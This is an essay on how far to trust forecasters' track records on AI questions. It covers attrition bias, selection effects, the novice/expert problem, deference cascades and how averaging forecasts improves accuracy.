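Studies in which researchers later found the missing results would be the best guide to which assumptions are reasonable. Weidmann and Miratrix (2021), in *Missing, presumed different*, assembled such a set from ten randomised trials in English schools. The trials tested programmes such as reading lessons and text messages to parents, and lost 19 per cent of their pupils on average. Nearly all the pupils, including those who had left the trials, later sat compulsory national tests, so Weidmann and Miratrix could estimate each programme's effect on 22 test results twice, once for the pupils who stayed and once for almost everyone.

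The two estimates were close. The typical bias was 0.026 standard deviations before adjusting for earlier test scores and other traits, and 0.015 after. The largest bias after adjustment was 0.034, which is below the 0.05 that evaluators of education research treat as a concern.

This was true even though the leavers differed from the stayers. Among pupils in the programmes, leavers scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than stayers on average, and 0.11 lower than stayers with similar backgrounds and earlier scores. In the comparison groups the gaps were 0.12 and 0.04, and the 0.04 gap could be due to chance. Weidmann and Miratrix conclude that researchers can't safely assume that results are missing at random.

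The bias was small partly because most pupils stayed and partly because both groups lost weaker pupils, so some of the error cancelled out when the groups were compared. If each group loses 19 per cent of its pupils, and those who stay outscore those who leave by 0.21 standard deviations in one group and 0.12 in the other, the two averages are inflated by 0.040 and 0.023 standard deviations, but the difference between them is distorted by only 0.017.

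Weidmann and Miratrix also complain that bounds are often far wider than any believable effect. They suggest testing a result against the worst case of dropout seen in their trials. For example, the REACH reading programme had an estimated effect of 0.33 standard deviations, but about 30 per cent of its pupils had left. In the worst observed case, the effect would still be about 0.25.

### Do the school results apply to forecasters?

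The largest gap between leavers and stayers in any of the school trials was 0.61 standard deviations, for science scores among pupils whose parents received text messages. If the 100 forecasters' scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, a gap that large would make the leavers 0.037 worse than the stayers, and the full panel would average 0.208, still just ahead of the rival's 0.21. But the first-wave gap in this invented panel was larger, at 0.042, or 0.7 standard deviations. The organisers should not claim a lead, because a panel's own records are a better guide than results from another field.

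Biases are probably larger among forecasters than in the school trials. A pupil may leave a trial because a new head teacher withdraws the whole school, whereas forecasters decide for themselves whether to leave and may know that they are doing badly. The school researchers could adjust for earlier test scores, which predict later ones well, but AI panels have few resolved questions to use in the same way. Weidmann and Miratrix suggest that dropout may be more harmful in more demanding programmes. Most of the school programmes lasted less than a year and took up little of the school day, while a tournament like the XPT demands a lot of its participants.

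The reassuring results also apply to differences between randomised groups. A panel that reports its own average has no second group to cancel out the error, and if it compares experts with superforecasters, the two groups may lose very different kinds of people.

Weidmann and Miratrix suspect that the way studies choose their participants distorts results more than dropout does. They cite an estimate that studying a non-random set of schools biased the results for one US reading programme by about 0.1 standard deviations, several times the typical bias from attrition. This problem is extreme in AI panels. Only 7 per cent of the experts on LEAP's list took part, so worst-case bounds on the share of the whole list holding any given view would be 93 percentage points apart.

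## When to defer to a forecaster with a good record

Deferring means adopting someone's forecast because of who they are, without checking their reasoning. Most people have little alternative on AI, because checking the arguments takes technical knowledge and a lot of reading. Even specialists often fail to settle these arguments among themselves. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). An outsider can use past accuracy as evidence without following the debate.

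Deference can be partial. If you and a forecaster make independent errors, and neither of you consistently leans too high or too low, the most accurate mix of your two forecasts gives theirs a weight of

w = y² / (y² + t²)

The weight to give a forecaster's probability is y²/(y² + t²), where y is your typical error and t is theirs. Suppose your probabilities are typically 30 points from the right figure and the forecaster's are 15 points away, which gives the forecaster a weight of 0.8. If they give an event a 60 per cent chance and you give it 20, the weighted average is 52 per cent. But if selection has made their record look better than it should, and their typical error is really 25 points, the weight falls to 0.59 and the average to 44 per cent.

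### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one expert over another when the two disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, calls it "extremely unpromising" for the novice to judge the issue directly, because experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman instead lists five kinds of evidence about the experts themselves: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

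Most of these are hard for a novice to use. A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, but a skilled debater can create the same impression. An expert's financial interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. The heads of AI companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress. That is a reason to discount their forecasts but not to ignore them, since Todd found that their forecasts were only slightly too optimistic about the 18 months to October 2026.

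Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust, but a novice who can't answer the questions seems unable to tell who answered them correctly. He replies that a question only experts can answer at one time may be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2000, only someone with specialist knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Anyone can now check whether AI reached gold level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. A forecast that humans will go extinct can never earn credit this way, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true.

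Goldman adds that many questions have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely. That holds only if the person was chosen in advance, not because they became known for being right. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely answers and 2,000 people guess in public. There is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them is right, and others will remember that person. The track-record test therefore needs a record that wasn't selected for its success, or at least a count of the people and predictions it was selected from. Goldman also suggests that experts with proven records can vouch for others, but if the first expert was only lucky, everyone they recommend receives unearned trust.

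### Inflated and deflated records

At a prediction-market conference in summer 2026, the founder of a company that builds AI forecasters said that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the exchange Kalshi. Alexander (2026) repeats this claim in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* and believes it. Someone who makes only fair bets has about a 1 in 57,000 chance (35 in 2,000,000) of reaching that sum before going broke. There are far fewer than 57,000 AI forecasting companies, so luck is a poor explanation if the account is accurate.

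Another founder's system was reportedly beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander acknowledges that luck could produce this result much more easily. He adds that the system had beaten two prediction markets by similar margins. Founders whose systems lost money had little reason to mention it. Before relying on either claim, you would want to know how many systems each company had tried and how many similar companies had failed.

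Critics can also make a record look worse than it is. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky was publicly putting the chance that AI would kill everyone at close to 100 per cent. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about the subject at length. The evidence included two fairly clear misses. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

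Garfinkel calls these examples "cherry-picked" and says that a full review would surely look better. A list of misses shows that someone has sometimes been badly overconfident, but not how often. Some of Garfinkel's other examples also depend on disputed judgements, such as whether Yudkowsky's arguments from the early 2010s justified his confidence in them. Garfinkel's conclusion holds despite these problems, because it is only that readers should withdraw extra trust, which a mixed record can't justify.

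### Records from other subjects and shorter horizons

A complete and honest record may still cover the wrong questions. Superforecasters earned their title in seasons of about nine months, each with more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). Most of those questions were geopolitical. Superforecasters predicted that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion by July.

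Knowledge of AI did not prevent similar mistakes. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd also cites, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, in November 2026.

AI forecasters have the same gap in their records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term ones with plentiful data, which suit AI. But Alexander (2026), who is enthusiastic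 about AI forecasters, also says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers need to learn how their success declines on less traditional questions, such as conditional forecasts of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

The XPT offers the most direct test of whether accuracy on short-term questions helps with long-term ones. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and forecasts of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-term accuracy in the XPT therefore gives readers little reason to favour either view.

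This result can't rule out a moderate relationship. Even if all 169 participants had usable scores, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.08 in either direction, and anything below about 0.15 would not be significant. Luck in the short-run scores also hides part of any real relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of variation in scores that reflects skill)

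If a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as about 0.15. The scores also came from a small set of short-term questions, many on subjects far from AI.

A strong correlation between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk would also have been hard to interpret. People who expected rapid progress did well on the AI questions and may also worry more about AI, but being right about benchmark scores doesn't make them right about extinction. For now, short-run accuracy in the XPT is no reason to prefer either group's estimate of long-run risk. More questions resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views of long-run risk.

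### When forecasters agree

People often defer to a group instead of a single person, on the grounds that so many experts can't all be wrong. Goldman shows when the number of experts matters. Suppose expert X is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false, so that X's belief doubles the odds. Starting from even odds, a novice should move to 67 per cent. If expert Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the odds double again and the novice should move to 80 per cent. In general, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

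P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is false)

Suppose Y repeats X's opinion 90 per cent of the time whether or not it is true. Y is then as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right (0.9/0.9 = 1), so Y's agreement is not evidence that X is right. A novice who is 67 per cent confident in X's opinion should stay at 67 per cent, even if a thousand people like Y agree with it.

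In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if followers choose their leader carefully. If someone compared ten forecasters before choosing X, their choice is some evidence that X is reliable, even if they now repeat whatever X says.

Forecasters on AI risk often share sources without copying one another. In the XPT, 42 per cent of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The organisers' background material on AI risk also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 per cent. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as that of two independent forecasters. Selection can make this worse. If the people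 who stay in a panel have similar backgrounds, they will seem to agree more than the original panel did.

Deferring to a good forecaster can make a group's average less accurate, because the group's forecasts are no longer independent. Suppose 100 people forecast independently, each with a typical error of 20 points, so that their average is typically off by 2 points. Then a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points replaces one of them, and 59 others adopt the newcomer's forecast. Those 59 have halved their typical error, but the group's average is now typically off by about 6 points, because 60 of the 100 forecasts contain the same mistake.

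Garfinkel worried that "deference cascades" of this kind were spreading excessive fear of AI, especially among newcomers who did not know how much opinions differed, though the evidence for this was anecdotal. People can avoid most of the damage by acting on a forecast that takes other people's views into account, but giving surveys the forecast they reached by themselves.

### Do top forecasters beat domain experts?

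People have also copied beliefs about forecasters from one another. One widely repeated claim is that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30 per cent, even though the analysts could read classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by the research consultancy Arb (2022), traces this claim to a study led by Seth Goldstein, a manager at IARPA. The study compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded on the same questions. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market.

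That method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, so it did not isolate the superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0 or 100 per cent. The analysts' market had few trades, which tends to make a market less accurate. When the project's volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. The researchers picked the best method after seeing the results, but several others came within 2 per cent of it, so that choice matters less than the difference between the two ways of combining forecasts.

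Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work at Good Judgment, confirm that no data exist on whether individual superforecasters were more accurate than individual analysts. They also do not know which 139 of that year's 161 questions were in the analysts' market. The analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered, since a specialist in African politics could trade on the price of the rouble.

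The error nevertheless appeared in a 2017 article by members of the Good Judgment Project, and Arb's own review repeated it until a reader objected. A newspaper column had reported a similar figure in November 2013, when fewer than 20 per cent of the study's questions had closed. Several authorities thus appeared to agree, but they were not independent checks of the claim.

Arb found surprisingly few fair comparisons between forecasters and experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of a different one, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3 per cent. In the later XPT, the two groups were about equal overall, although the experts did better on AI progress.

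In 2022 Arb suggested, with 40 per cent confidence, that machine-learning specialists who enjoy forecasting might be a better choice than generalists for questions about AI. The XPT's AI results fit this suggestion. Atanasov and Himmelstein's review ranks expertise last among five kinds of evidence about forecasting skill. Both could be right, because qualifications could help a group as a whole on a technical subject even if they are a poor guide to who is best within it. Specialists with forecasting records are therefore the first choice for questions about what AI models will be able to do, while superforecasters have a stronger claim on questions about how governments will respond.

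### The cost of refusing to defer

People who distrust every forecaster's record usually fall back on their own untested judgement. In the XPT, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the third percentile of participants. Most readers would therefore have done better to adopt almost any participant's forecasts than to use their own. Some skill also lasts. Among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, about two thirds of a typical lead carried over to the next year.

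Readers can instead extend the current trend, a rule that individual XPT participants failed to beat. But a trend doesn't help in forecasting an event that has never happened.

Averaging many forecasts reduces the need to identify the best forecaster. For the Brier score,

score of the average forecast = average score − variance of the forecasts

Suppose four people give an event chances of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, average 0.30. The average of their forecasts, 50 per cent, scores 0.25, and the difference of 0.05 is the variance of the four forecasts. Someone who picked one of the four at random would therefore expect to do worse than someone who averaged them all.

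The XPT used medians, which work similarly. They beat individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, enough to move a middling forecaster to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a rule predicting no change, but none that they beat a rule extending the trend.

Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares. In the survey behind Epoch AI's review of 2025, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, close to the actual score of 40.7. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

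Including everyone can also make an average worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares teams of bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. A sensible compromise is to use track records to exclude weak forecasters and then average the rest. This requires much less evidence from the records than identifying the single best forecaster.

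### Signs of skill in short records

Tournaments about AI rarely have 100 questions that resolve within a year, so organisers need other ways to identify skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected more than 40 measures and sorted them into five categories. The categories, roughly from most to least strongly related to skill, are past accuracy, closeness to other people's forecasts, behaviour, psychological tests and expertise.

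Measures of closeness to the crowd can score forecasters before any question resolves because they use the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome. If the crowd gives an event a 30 per cent chance, someone who says 40 scores 0.01 and someone who says 80 scores 0.25, where lower is better. This is useful when the crowd is roughly right, but it penalises people who see a change coming before others do. For example, Todd told LEAP that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. AI had reached 94 per cent by September, so Todd was closer than most, but a score based on closeness to the panel would have penalised Todd's forecast for being higher.

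A related method asks people to predict what others will forecast, and the XPT used it to reward participants on long-run questions. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk. These participants also made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. This suggests that they misjudged other people's opinions, which is a reason for some caution about their judgement in general. It is not direct evidence about AI, because someone can misjudge what others think and still be right about the risk.

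Behaviour is harder to fake over a long period. Organisers can see how often people update, how far they move each time and whether their probabilities are consistent. They can also test whether someone's forecasts move too much. If a person updates correctly, the squares of their changes should add up, on average over many questions, to the fall in p(1 − p), where p is their current probability. Someone who goes from 50 per cent to 70, back to 50, up to 70 and back again has squared changes totalling 0.16, but p(1 − p) starts and ends at 0.25, a fall of zero. A single question like this can't establish overreaction, because the news may really have gone back and forth, but the same pattern on 50 questions would suggest it.

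Short tests of numeracy, logical reasoning and open-mindedness can identify promising people before they make any forecasts. AI Impacts describes a model of Good Judgment Project data that combined such traits with training, teamwork, deliberation and updating. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it explained about 41 per cent of the variation. A test alone would explain less. Political knowledge also distinguished the best forecasters, but it may matter less for questions about AI. These signs are most useful for choosing whom to include in an average, and are too weak to justify adopting one person's forecast outright.

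### Questions to ask of any record

Suppose a forecaster's published record implies a typical error of 15 points and yours is 30, so the starting weight is 0.8.

**How many people began?** If a forecaster attracted attention by finishing first among 100, their record needs shrinking towards the group's average to correct for luck. If that raises their estimated error to 22 points, the weight on their forecast falls to 0.65. The record needs much less correction if you chose the forecaster before the results were known.

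When forecasters drop out of a group, the errors of those who stayed don't change, but their comparison with others does. An average rank among those who stayed deserves more weight than it seems to if weak forecasters left, and a high rank deserves less if strong ones left. If you are deferring to a panel's average, it helps to calculate how much the missing members could have changed it.

A reader deciding whether to defer to a forecaster can check which questions the forecaster skipped, and compare them with other people on the questions both answered. A forecaster who avoided the subject you care about deserves only the weight you would give a typical participant, which is 0.59 if a typical participant's error is 25 points.

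How much weight a forecaster deserves depends partly on which questions are still unresolved. If only fast progress could have settled the questions so far, an optimist should not get more weight for being right about them until you have also counted the milestones that did not arrive on time. If no question as distant as yours has resolved, the forecaster's weight should stay close to a typical participant's.

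If a forecaster or an admirer picked the claims in the forecaster's record and no full list exists, the forecaster should get the same deference as someone equally knowledgeable with no record. The same applies if a critic picked the misses.

Often nobody can answer all of these questions, but the decision may not depend on the answers. Suppose again that the forecaster says 60 per cent and you say 20, and that a precaution is worth taking if the chance is above 30 per cent. Giving the forecaster any weight above 0.25 then justifies the precaution. The weight falls below that only if the forecaster's typical error exceeds 52 points, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent. If the precaution is worthwhile only above 50 per cent, the weight has to exceed 0.75, which requires a typical error below about 17 points. In that case, correcting the forecaster's record from 15 points to 22 would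 reverse the decision.
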